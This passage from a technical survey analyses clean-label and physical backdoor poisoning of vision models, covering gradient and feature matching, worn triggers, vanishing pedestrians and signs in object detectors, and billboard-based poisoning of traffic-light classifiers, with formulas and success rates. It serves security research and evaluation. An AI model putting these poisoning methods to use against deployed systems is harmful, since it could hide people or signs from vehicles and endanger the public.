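The percentages can't be used to rank the triggers, because the attackers had very different powers. It makes more sense to start from how an attacker could reach the system. If outsiders can contribute labelled photographs to a face-recognition dataset, sunglasses, bandanas and similar accessories are the first things to test. If the model comes from a public download site, the attacker may have controlled everything, including which lookalike objects the model learned to ignore, so passing a test with a few common objects is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Even when a fixed camera uses a carefully guarded model, someone still needs to check whether anything new has appeared on the wall it faces.

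## Correctly labelled poisons that must work on a real object

Most of the attacks with worn triggers in the previous section relied on mislabelled training images. A clean-label attacker instead makes faint changes to genuine pictures of the target class, which keep their correct labels. The training images need not show anyone wearing the attacker's sunglasses, but the trained model must still respond when someone wearing a real pair walks past the camera. A related attack uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular object, such as a certain car, from any angle.

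### A training run inside an optimisation

Let $\tilde x$ be a picture that the attacker wants the model to misread, such as an employee in sunglasses, and let $y_t$ be the target class, such as the company's chief executive. The attacker's nested problem is then

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\ell(F_{\theta(\delta)}(\tilde x), y_t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(F_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

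The change $\delta_i$ is zero for images the attacker does not control. For the others it is at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, typically 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. All the labels $y_i$ are correct.

The problem is hard because the pixels affect the attacker's loss only through the weights that training produces. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, derive the exact gradient for a measure $A$ of how far the trained weights are from what the attacker wants:

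$$\nabla_\delta A = -\,G^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta A$$

The matrix $G$ describes how changes to the poisons' pixels affect the training gradient, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $H$ would have more than 100 trillion entries, which makes it too large to invert.

An earlier attack, MetaPoison, simulated a few training steps and differentiated through them. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) reported that on CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, while their own method took less than four hours.

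Some attacks need less compute because they replace the inner training run with a comparison between a poison and the attacked picture on a surrogate model. Feature matching compares the features the model computes from each, while gradient matching compares how each would change the model's weights.

### Matching features

A classifier's last layer does not receive the image. It receives features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. If two images have the same features, the last layer has to give them the same label. Poison Frogs used this to attack a single picture, and Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, extended it to any source-class picture that contains a trigger:

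$$\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde s)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Suppose $t$ is a photograph of a terrier and $\tilde s$ is a photograph of a slot machine with a small coloured patch pasted on it. The poison $z$ looks like the terrier, but its features $f(z)$ are close to those of the patched slot machine. Training on $z$ with the correct label "terrier" moves the boundary between the classes so that some patched slot machines fall on the terrier side.

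A poison matched to one picture would probably work only for that picture and patch position. The program therefore draws new source images and patch positions at every step. It pairs each patched image with the nearest unpaired poison in feature space and reduces the distance between them. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) over scenes and positions, although the patch stays a flat digital square.

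Saha and colleagues tested ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. They added 100 poisons to 800 target-class images and retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older network, to separate the two classes. The patch covered less than 2% of the image and reduced accuracy on source images to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is assigned to the target class, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time. Mislabelled poisons with a visible patch reduced accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack here. Patch size mattered much more. Doubling the patch's width reduced accuracy to 11.8%, while halving it reduced accuracy only to 63.0%.

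Those results depend on the victim keeping the layers that the attacker matched. When a variant of the attack matched features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% if the victim retrained one layer and 64.6% if the victim retrained three. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (*Sleeper Agent*, 2021) trained whole networks from scratch on such poisons, and the attack's success rate averaged about 4% over three architectures. A network that starts from random weights learns its own features, which may not resemble the surrogate's.

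### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues craft correctly labelled images that imitate the effect of training on the attacked picture with the wrong label. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the attacked picture would produce with the label $y_t$, and let $g_p$ be the average gradient of the poisons with their true labels:

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(F_\theta(\tilde x), y_t), \qquad g_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(F_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

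If the two were equal throughout training, each step on the poisons would also teach the model the wrong label. Gradients change greatly in size as training goes on, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. They minimise the cosine distance

$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

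A small gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ using a gradient $g$ changes the attacker's loss by about $-\alpha\langle g_t, g\rangle$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss. The loss therefore falls whenever the angle between $g$ and $g_t$ is less than 90 degrees. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin and the steps are small enough, the victim's own training converges to a local minimum or another stationary point of the attacker's loss.

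This assumption is strong, because the attacker crafts the poisons on one set of weights, while the victim's training passes through thousands of others, and $g$ also includes all the clean images. Geiping and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring the alignment during training. The alignment stayed positive on average throughout when the training data included poisons, but without them it turned negative after an early phase, so ordinary training was working against the attacker.

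Witches' Brew applies EOT to the victim's data augmentation, in a step called differentiable augmentation. At each update, it randomly shifts and crops each poison, sometimes flips it, calculates the loss on the result, and backpropagates through these operations to the original pixels.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned, the attack succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and recovered to 91.25% when both did. Each figure comes from ten random cases, with eight newly trained models per case.

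The attack also worked on ImageNet, succeeding 80% of the time when 0.05% of the dataset was poisoned with pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. All the poisons come from the target class, which is one of a thousand, so these roughly 640 images make up about half of that class. An attacker who posts a few pictures online would control far less than that.

Witches' Brew targets one fixed image file, and its success rate falls quickly with more targets. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate was 90% for one image, 65% for two and 36% for four. These images had little in common apart from their class. Views of one object should share more, but an attacker who wants a model to misclassify a real object must still cover many images of it.

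### Sleeper Agent and the hidden patch

Sleeper Agent (Souri and colleagues) extends gradient matching to backdoor attacks that use a trigger. Here $g_t$ is the average gradient over many source-class images that contain the trigger patch and are labelled as the target class. The poisons themselves do not contain the patch.

Plain gradient matching was weak at this. With the patch always in the bottom-right corner, it succeeded 19% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Random patch positions raised this to 34%. Two further changes brought it to 85%:

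- The attacker poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients, because they affect the weights most.
- The attacker retrains the surrogate on the current poisons four times during crafting. A surrogate that has seen only clean images responds differently from the victim's model, which will train on the poisons.

The 85% success rate required 500 poisons, 1% of the dataset and 10% of the target class. With 50 poisons, the rate was 25%. Halving the largest allowed pixel change from 16 to 8 out of 255 reduced success from 85% to 37%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the dataset poisoned. It worked on nearly all patched images for some class pairs but on few for others.

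Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 worked on about 30% of images when the victim used another architecture. Crafting them on several architectures at once, none of them the victim's, raised the average to 54%. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the victim's network, but all these results are for patches pasted into image files.

### Sunglasses, a beard, a tennis ball and a phone

Dao and colleagues (AAAI 2026) replaced the pasted patch with photographs of real objects. The victim adapts a pre-trained network, either by training only a new last layer or by retraining the whole network. The attacker knows the architecture, can alter some target-class images, and has photographs of the source class with the trigger.

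The face recognition dataset had 12,675 clean images of 100 people, ten volunteers and 90 public figures, plus 9,790 photographs of the volunteers with seven different triggers. The animal dataset had 14,081 clean images of 46 species, plus 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The animal task is harder because the trigger can appear anywhere in the picture and at many sizes, while sunglasses always sit on the eyes.

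They treat the attack as dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few images that have the same effect on a model. Here the large set consists of the mislabelled trigger photographs that a dirty-label attacker would use, and the few images are the poisons. The attack has three versions, which differ in what they match.

**Parameter matching** trains a copy of the surrogate for $m$ steps on the mislabelled photographs, which moves its weights from $\theta^*_t$ to $\theta^*_{t+m}$. It then adjusts the poisons so that one training step on them gets as close as possible to the same place:

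$$A_{PM} = \frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_{t+1}(\delta)\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta^*_t\|_2^2}$$

Both start from the same weights, so the value is 1 if the step on the poisons changes nothing and 0 if it covers the whole distance.

**Gradient matching** uses the cosine distance, as Sleeper Agent does, with two main changes. The attacker crafts the poisons against surrogate weights saved at several stages of training, and the attacker's loss is now the gap between the source and target scores. Dao and colleagues found that this loss worked better, but Geiping and colleagues had found that a loss of this type lowered success from 91% to 78% in their setting, so its advantage is not general.

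**Feature matching** makes the average features of the poisons resemble the average features of the trigger photographs:

$$A_{FM} = \Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} f(x_j + \delta_j) \Big\|_2^2$$

Saha and colleagues matched individual pairs instead. When the victim retrained the whole network, this succeeded on about 1% of tennis-ball photographs, compared with 57.5% for matching the averages.

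The main tests used 26 to 30 poisons, which is 10% of the target class and under 0.3% of the whole dataset, with changes of at most 16 out of 255. The attacker crafted them on three surrogates and retrained these three times. These are the average success rates over three trials, in per cent, next to those for mislabelled photographs of the trigger:

| Trigger | What the victim trains | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Mislabelled photographs |
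|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | last layer | 88.6 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Sunglasses | whole network | 65.8 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Fake beard | last layer | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Fake beard | whole network | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tennis ball | last layer | 93.8 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Tennis ball | whole network | 26.9 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 73.0 |
| Phone | last layer | 84.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 77.9 |
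| Phone | whole network | 2.2 | 61.5 | 32.2 | 56.4 |

Physical backdoors can now work even when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. On faces, gradient matching and feature matching were about as effective as mislabelling. On animals, with the whole network retrained, only gradient matching did as well as mislabelling. For the tennis ball, its lead over mislabelling was within the spread of the three trials.

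The success rates are probably lower on photographs the attacker has never seen, because Dao and colleagues crafted the poisons with half of the source class's trigger photographs and then measured success on all of them. If the attack worked on every photograph in the first half, 75.3% overall would mean only 50.6% on the rest, and the phone's 61.5% would mean 23%. The face results hardly change, since 99.1% overall means at least 98.2% on the unseen half. Each trigger was also tested on only one pair of classes, and *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that success depended on the pair and the trigger.

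The number of poisons mattered more than their visibility. In a separate series with the tennis ball and gradient matching, poisoning 2.5% of the target class gave 16.5% success, 10% gave 64.6%, and 30% gave 93.2%. At the 10% rate, reducing the largest pixel change from 16 to 4 out of 255 lowered success by less than ten percentage points, so defenders should not count on seeing the noise. Sleeper Agent's success fell far more after a smaller reduction, perhaps because its victims trained from scratch, whereas a pre-trained network already has features that respond to the small changes.

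### Memorising a trigger or generalising from it

Dao and colleagues argue that a digital backdoor works by memorisation, since the same pixels appear in training and in use. A physical trigger such as a tennis ball appears at different sizes, in different positions and under different light, so a physical backdoor has to generalise. They attribute the weaker results of mislabelled photographs to memorisation, and say their own attack teaches the model features that generalise.

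The first half of the argument fits what other researchers found when they moved a static trigger by a few pixels. It also fits Dao and colleagues' own tests, in which mislabelled poisons with a pasted trigger did much worse than photographed ones. But a network can evidently generalise from mislabelled photographs, rather than only memorise them, when they cover enough of the variation. Thirty of them with sunglasses gave 99.5% success, even though a face can be photographed in hundreds more ways than that.

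On the animal task, the clean-label attacker also had more information than the dirty-label attacker. If the 1,406 trigger photographs divide about equally between the three objects, the clean-label attacker crafted its poisons with around 235 views of the tennis ball, while the dirty-label attacker inserted about 27. Compressing many views into a few poisons is an advantage when the attacker can insert only a few images, but it may explain the whole difference between the attacks, even if neither memorises or generalises more than the other. A fairer test would give both attackers the same photographs and score them on new ones.

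The claim that the poisons contain features of the trigger has better support. Dao and colleagues' pictures show the outlines of sunglasses and a beard in poisoned faces, and several tennis balls in the noise added to a photo of a koala. The trigger is therefore less hidden than the attack's description suggests, and someone who compared a poison with the original image could guess the trigger object.

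Trigger features alone cannot explain why the poisons work. When Dao and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the real trigger, the attack succeeded 0% of the time. The network could already recognise the person, so it could classify these photographs correctly without learning that sunglasses indicate the class. The poisons probably have to contain some features of the source class too. The earlier version of the study reports evidence that they do, and it also reports accidental activations.

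The model may therefore sometimes mistake the source person for the target without any trigger. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, but that does not rule this out. Each volunteer supplied about 334 of the 12,675 clean images, or 2.6%, so a two-point drop could come from errors on three quarters of one person's pictures. A tester should check accuracy on the source class separately.

### One architecture, or four

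Poisons crafted with the tennis ball on one architecture rarely worked on another. Dao and colleagues tested ResNet-18, MobileNet, VGG11 and the small transformer DeiT-tiny, this time poisoning 20% of the target class. The attack's success rate was between 81.5% and 91.5% when attacker and victim used the same convolutional network, but at most 2.4% in the twelve mismatched combinations.

Crafting the poisons on all four networks together gave 87.4% on ResNet-18, 88.5% on MobileNet, 93.7% on VGG11 and 37.2% on DeiT-tiny. Dao and colleagues conclude that such poisons carry universal trigger features. The test shows that one set of poisons can work on four networks, but every victim's architecture was among the surrogates, so it doesn't show whether the poisons would work on a fifth. Souri and colleagues checked this in some of their tests by leaving the victim's architecture out of the surrogates.

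Even so, keeping the architecture secret may protect a model less than one would expect from the near-zero figures. Many developers start from one of a few popular pre-trained networks, and an attacker with more computing time can craft poisons against all of them.

### A car from every side

Geiping and colleagues illustrate their attack, Witches' Brew, with a luggage scanner that learns to pass one particular bag as safe. A real bag would reach the scanner at a different angle each time, but the attack optimises for one picture. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested the effect of changing the angle, using photographs of cars from all the way around. When the attacker knew only one view, the attack worked mostly on test views from the same range of angles.

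They then gave the attacker ten views of each car and tested only on the others. The attacker must find poisons that also work on the views in between. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that poisons need to match the gradient's length as well as its direction.

Take a network with only two weights. The attacked photographs give a gradient $g_t = (3, 4)$, with length 5, and the poisons give $g_p = (0.3, 0.4)$, with length 0.5. The cosine distance is

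$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{3 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.4}{5 \times 0.5} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{2.5} = 0$$

so Witches' Brew would treat the match as perfect. The squared Euclidean distance is

$$D_{ED} = (3 - 0.3)^2 + (4 - 0.4)^2 = 7.29 + 12.96 = 20.25$$

which reveals that the poisons push the weights only a tenth as hard. Suppose the clean images in the same training step contribute $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The sum is then $(-0.3, -0.4)$, and the step moves the model away from the attacker's goal. If the poisons had matched the full $(3, 4)$, the sum would have been $(2.4, 3.2)$ and the attacker would have gained.

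Short poison gradients are the normal case. A correctly labelled image that the model already classifies well has a low loss and hardly changes the weights, while a car with the wrong label has a high loss. Sleeper Agent partly dealt with this by choosing images with large gradients. Chen, Zhao and colleagues put the length into the crafting loss, in two versions:

$$D_{add} = \frac{\sqrt{D_{ED}}}{\|g_t\|} + D_{\cos}, \qquad D_{mul} = D_{ED} \cdot D_{\cos}$$

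In the example, $D_{add} = 4.5/5 + 0 = 0.9$, so the program would keep lengthening the poison gradient. But $D_{mul} = 20.25 \times 0 = 0$, so with the product it would stop at the short gradient. Real gradients in millions of dimensions never align exactly, so the product still penalises errors in both length and direction, with a smaller penalty on length as the direction improves. This agrees with their measurements, in which the product matched direction better and the sum matched length better.

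A longer gradient can help with unseen views because, to a first approximation, a step along $g_p$ lowers the attacker's loss for every view whose gradient points less than 90 degrees away from $g_p$, and a longer step lowers it more. Chen, Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small step. A longer step does not help with a view whose gradient points more than 90 degrees away, so the ten known views still have to represent the object reasonably well.

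These are the success rates on unseen views, in per cent, when attacker and victim used the same architecture:

| Dataset and network | Direction only | Euclidean only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ConvNet | 30.38 | 75.43 | 82.30 | 76.48 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.15 | 77.30 | 80.18 | 84.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.40 | 87.29 | 88.85 | 90.13 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 67.03 | 68.09 | 73.69 | 81.87 |
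| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 48.41 | 16.53 | 45.13 | 56.16 |

Averaged over the four CIFAR-10 networks, the product raised success from 63.74% to 83.23%, a gain of 19.49 percentage points that Chen, Zhao and colleagues report as a 19.49% improvement. Much of it comes from the small ConvNet, and without that network the gain is 10.6 points. The ConvNet result is not surprising, because Geiping and colleagues had already found that Euclidean distance works better on thin networks and cosine distance on wide ones. The smaller gains on the other networks are better evidence for the new loss.

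With ten known views, ordinary gradient matching already reached 82.4% on ResNet-18 without any attention to length. The unseen views were also fairly close to the known ones. If the attacker's ten photographs were evenly spaced around the car, every test view was within about 18 degrees of one of them.

### Why transforming the known photographs did not help

When Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied data augmentation to the known target photographs in ordinary gradient matching, the attack succeeded less often. They conclude that digital transformations differ fundamentally from physical variation, and that the poisons waste part of their limited effect on variations that never occur. This counts against using EOT to create more photographs when an attacker has only ten.

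The second explanation seems right, but the first is too broad. Their experiments used only flips and small crops as augmentation. Cropping a picture of a car's front never reveals its boot, so the transformations did not include the views on which the attack had to work. The 3D-printed turtle worked from many sides because Athalye and colleagues rendered it from many sides. A poisoner with a 3D scan of the car could do the same, and the failure of flips and crops is weak evidence of how well that would work.

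Optimising for irrelevant transformations also weakens a poisoning attack. When the number of poisoned images and the change allowed to each pixel are fixed, the poisoner cannot compensate with a more visible pattern and has to spread the same effect over more cases, as when Witches' Brew attacked four images instead of one.

Augmenting the poisons, by contrast, remained important. With the product loss on CIFAR-10, success was 90.13% when both sides used augmentation, 62.88% when only the victim did, and 33.57% when only the attacker did. An attacker can often guess and exactly reproduce the crops and flips that the victim's software applies to the poisons. For physical variation in how the car appears, real photographs were the better sample, since success rose as the attacker collected more views. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim uses augmentation does best to leave it out,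 since success was then 62.88% if the victim used it and 79.42% if not.

### Other objects and other networks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues varied the background and light as well as the viewpoint, photographing a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard in two scenes. The attacker received ten photographs from each scene. On 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining photographs, compared with 0% without poisoning. Those photographs came from the same two scenes, so the experiment still doesn't test whether the attack works when an object is moved to a new place.

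The poison rate was 0.5% of the whole dataset. With 100 classes of about equal size, that is half of the target class, the same share as for Witches' Brew on ImageNet. On the full ImageNet dataset, the attack succeeded on 99.21% of car photographs and 100% of the handmade set, but each figure comes from a single trial.

These poisons transferred between architectures much better than those of Dao and colleagues. Poisons crafted on VGG11 succeeded 80.17% of the time on ResNet-18, 74.42% on MobileNet-V2 and 61.09% on LeViT-384, which has transformer attention layers. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot, as poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded only 17.18% of the time on VGG11. All these victim models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, whereas Dao and colleagues' victims started from different pre-trained weights, which may be why their poisons transferred so poorly.

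An attack that carries over to new views of one car might also carry over to similar cars. The drop of only 0.16 points in ResNet-18's overall CIFAR-10 accuracy does not rule this out, because misclassifying a few car models would hardly affect that figure. In another test, Chen, Zhao and colleagues aimed for a wider effect by giving the attacker 20 photographs of one bird species. With the product loss, the attack succeeded on 71.24% of other photographs of that species, so it was not limited to a single object.

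The poisons never pass through a camera, but processing the image files can still disrupt their fine noise. When the victim compressed all training images as JPEG, attack success on the cars fell from 90.13% to 0.07%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.99% to 83.60%. Storing fewer brightness levels per pixel reduced success to 2.48% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The attacker had not prepared for either change. Witches' Brew recovered most of its success by including the victim's crops when crafting the poisons, so an attacker who expects compression could probably recover some success by including that too.

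## Object detectors, vehicles and robots

Most of the attacks so far targeted models that give each picture one label. A car's object detector has to locate every object in a scene, and a robot's model has to turn camera images into movements. These tasks let an attacker aim for new kinds of harm, such as making a pedestrian vanish from the detector's output or a robot arm pick up the wrong object. They also make the attack harder, because the trigger can appear at any size and position, among objects the attacker did not choose, and has to keep working from one frame to the next.

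### When has an object vanished?

A predicted box counts as finding an object if it overlaps the object's true box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At the common threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size still passes when it is a third of its width off to one side. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises a detector's accuracy over all classes, and it falls when the detector misses objects or draws false boxes.

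In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies had overestimated how well backdoors work on object detectors. A detector can draw two boxes around one object, so a stop sign may receive the attacker's label, such as a speed limit, and also keep its own. A car that detects both may well still stop. They tested an older attack, BadDet, on COCO, a dataset of about 118,000 training photographs of everyday scenes in 80 classes. On one detector, the attack added the target label to 99.5% of objects with the trigger, but the detector still found the original class on 75.9% of them.

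Some studies of attacks that make objects vanish measured success by the fall in mAP, but stray boxes can lower mAP even when the detector still finds every object. A better test would measure the share of individual objects that disappeared and, for a misclassification attack, the share that kept their true label.

### A trigger that grows with its wearer

A pattern on a shirt looks smaller when the wearer is farther from the camera, but many earlier attacks pasted a trigger of one fixed size onto every training image. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) scaled the trigger to the box around each person. Their attacker trains a YOLOv5 detector to ignore anyone with a certain face printed on their clothes, then offers the model for download. With 10% of labelled objects poisoned, the scaled trigger hid 85.9% of people in edited COCO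 images, compared with 31% to 50% for fixed-size triggers.

They then added a form of adversarial training. If $\hat x$ is an image with the trigger, $y$ its true labels and $\hat y$ the poisoned ones, each round has two steps:

$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta}\big[L_v(\hat x + \Delta, \hat x) - L_y(\hat x + \Delta, y)\big], \qquad \min_\theta L_B(F_\theta(\hat x + \Delta^*), \hat y)$$

$L_v$ measures how much the noise $\Delta$ disturbs the network's internal features, and $L_y$ is the ordinary detection loss. The first step therefore looks for noise on the trigger that makes the person detectable again, and the second trains the network to hide the person despite this noise. This applies MaxOT's worst-case search to the weights instead of the pattern. With strong random noise on the images, it raised the attack's success rate from 58.7% to 82.1%. Under heavy motion blur, the success rate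 was still only 34%, and it fell to 15% as the blur increased.

Qian and colleagues tested the attack by printing the face on a T-shirt and filming the wearer with a phone in a corridor and on a rooftop, in sun and in rain. Over nine videos, the detector missed the wearer 36% to 78% of the time. An older backdoored detector missed the wearer 3% to 22% of the time, and a clean one at most 5%. The older detector appears to have lacked both changes, so the videos don't show how much each contributed. Rain did not weaken the attack. The detector missed the wearer an average of 69% of the time in the three rainy videos, compared with 53% in the three sunny ones on the same roof.

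Viewing angle was a bigger obstacle. In a rendered 3D scene, the attack hid a figure every time it faced the camera, but only 29% of the time when it turned by 60 degrees. The reported rates differ by multiples of about 4 points, so each is probably based on 24 images. A shirt that works in 60% of frames also does not hide its wearer for long. If the system retains detections between frames, as the commercial sign-recognition systems described earlier do, a single detection may be enough to register the person.

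### Writing the attack into the loss

Poisoned labels teach a detector what to output when the trigger is present, but they do not reliably stop it from also finding the original object. BadDet+ adds a penalty for exactly that. The attacker needs control of the training code, a much stronger position than supplying data. For every predicted box $j$ that overlaps an object $i$ with the trigger, the loss gains

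$$-\log\big[1 - \sigma(z_{j,y_i} - \tau)\big]$$

where $z_{j,y_i}$ is the box's score for the object's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score 5 units below the threshold costs about 0.007, a score at the threshold 0.69, and a score 5 units above it 5.0. Training pushes the true class down until the penalty nearly disappears. The ordinary detection loss then fills the gap, either with the attacker's label or with "background", in which case the object vanishes.

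Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on traffic-sign photographs with a small blue square pasted onto signs in half of the images. They tested them on new edited images and on photographs of signs that carried a physical trigger. These are the shares of signs that vanished, in per cent, for triggers in fixed positions. The older attack deletes the boxes of poisoned signs from the training labels:

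| Detector | Older attack, edited | Older attack, physical | BadDet+, edited | BadDet+, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0 | 14.5 | 93.8 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 94.4 | 70.3 | 97.8 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 | 35.5 | 93.0 | 65.6 |

BadDet+'s success rate fell by 13 to 34 percentage points when the trigger was physical, but every detector still missed most signs. Training with the square in random positions gave similar success rates on the photographs, 62% to 77%, so the attacker need not place the sticker precisely. The backdoor also reduced mAP most for DINO, the most vulnerable detector, from 59.3 to 53.2, while the others lost between 1 and 4 points.

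Changing a sign's label worked less well. With physical triggers, the detectors gave the attacker's label to 68–90% of signs but still detected the true class on 19–44%. On YOLOv5, the older BadDet did better than BadDet+ on both measures, so the penalty does not always improve the attack.

### One mug for the whole scene

The blue square affects only the sign it is stuck to. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use a trigger that can sit anywhere in the picture and affect other objects in it. Their attacker photographs a mug from several sides and pastes the photos into training images at random sizes and positions. In one version, the detector then labels every object in a picture containing the mug as a "person". In others, it misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

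The random positions matter because a trigger trained in one place can fail elsewhere. Liu and colleagues slid a 50-pixel trigger across 640-pixel images in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the success rate over all the positions. A BadNets trigger that was always in the top-left corner during training succeeded 94.4% of the time there, averaged over six attack goals, but only 20.5% across the whole image. The mug succeeded 94.2% of the time in the corner and 91.4% across the image. The mug attack required poisoning 30% of the whole dataset for most goals that change labels and 70% for those that make objects disappear, which only someone who controls the training could do.

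Liu and colleagues call the attack practical, but these figures come from pictures of a mug pasted into COCO images. A pasted mug casts no shadow, has no hand around it, and keeps sharp edges when the rest of the picture is blurred. The random views, sizes and positions are a good transformation distribution for a detector, but they leave out much of what a camera adds. BadCLIP's trigger failed when printed, so it would be unwise to treat the 91.4% as a physical result.

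Another risk is that other mugs could activate the backdoor by accident. COCO has many correctly labelled cups, which may help the network distinguish the attacker's mug from others, much as eyeglasses in the clean data made the sunglasses backdoor more selective. A tester would need to show the camera a few dozen other mugs to find out.

### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses as its trigger the relation between two ordinary objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, so the attacker needs no special object. The attacker changes only the labels, not the images or the training code, as a dishonest annotation company could.

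The attacker finds suitable pictures from the boxes in the existing labels. With $x$ measured from the left of the image and $y$ from the top, the box of person $p$ and the box of umbrella $u$ must satisfy

$$y_u^{\min} < y_p^{\min} < y_u^{\max}, \qquad x_u^{\min} < x_p^{\min} < x_p^{\max} < x_u^{\max}$$

The top of the person falls within the height of the umbrella, and the umbrella extends past the person on both sides. In COCO, 1,779 training images, or 1.5% of the dataset, contain such a pair. The attacker relabels each of these people as a stop sign or deletes their box. The attack became unreliable below a poison rate of about 0.9%, so the chosen arrangement must be common enough to reach that rate.

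Zhao and colleagues filmed people with umbrellas indoors, in a backlit corridor, in shade and in strong sun, at 1 to 17 metres and from every side. Over six videos, the attack's success rate averaged 98.8% to 99.7%, depending on the detector and the attack's goal. In three more videos, the person kept moving the umbrella in and out of the trigger arrangement, and the success rate averaged 95% to 98%. These are the best physical results of any detector attack covered here, and the attacker had the least control over training.

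COCO's umbrella pictures come from many cameras, places and kinds of weather, and this variety probably took the place of simulation, as with the worn objects that Wenger and colleagues photographed. The evidence is weaker than the nine videos' roughly 17,000 frames suggest, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the last three videos show only two people and two umbrellas.

The backdoor sometimes activated when the umbrella was just outside the defined arrangement. The average rate was under 4%, but it reached 11% in one video on YOLO-V8. In YOLO-V3, the backdoor appeared on a coarse output grid but not on a finer one, probably because each cell of the fine grid covers too little of the image to include both person and umbrella. YOLO relies on the finer grid to detect small objects, so the attack might not work on pedestrians much further away than 17 metres.

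An umbrella is also too common to be a secret trigger. On a wet day, this backdoor would hide pedestrians from the detector all over a city, which makes it dangerous but hard to miss. The model's owner might even notice it before release. If the arrangement is as common in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training images, about 75 of them should trigger the backdoor. The owner would not see this in the overall mAP, which fell by less than one point, but would see it by examining the people the detector missed.

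### Teaching a car through its surroundings

All of these attackers change files or training code, but *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes one who changes only the physical scene. A company trains a traffic-light classifier in one town, then retrains it in another on pictures its cars collect there. The attacker rents electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights. While the cars collect data, each billboard shows a dog when the light beside it is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. This is clean-label poisoning, because the company's staff label every light correctly.

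The network learns to use the animal pictures as well as the lights, because both predict the label. Once the cars are in service, the attacker swaps the pictures. The cat now appears at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow, so each picture predicts the wrong label.

The whole experiment took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The original classifier scored 99.57% in the first town but only 65.51% in the second, which is why it needed retraining. After clean retraining, it reached 98.25%, even with billboards in the test images. Poisoned retraining gave these accuracies under attack:

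| Lights with billboards in training, out of 37 | Accuracy, billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, billboards at other lights too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 33.89% | not applicable |

Three billboards were enough to cause errors on nearly a quarter of the images, and the model also applied the false association at junctions where the attacker had shown nothing during training. Moving the billboards by a few metres made little difference. If the model had relied on the billboards alone, it would have scored zero with all 37 lights affected, so it still used the lights themselves to some extent.

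Retraining less of the network helped a little. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when the company retrained about a fifth of the weights and 62.4% when it retrained all of them.

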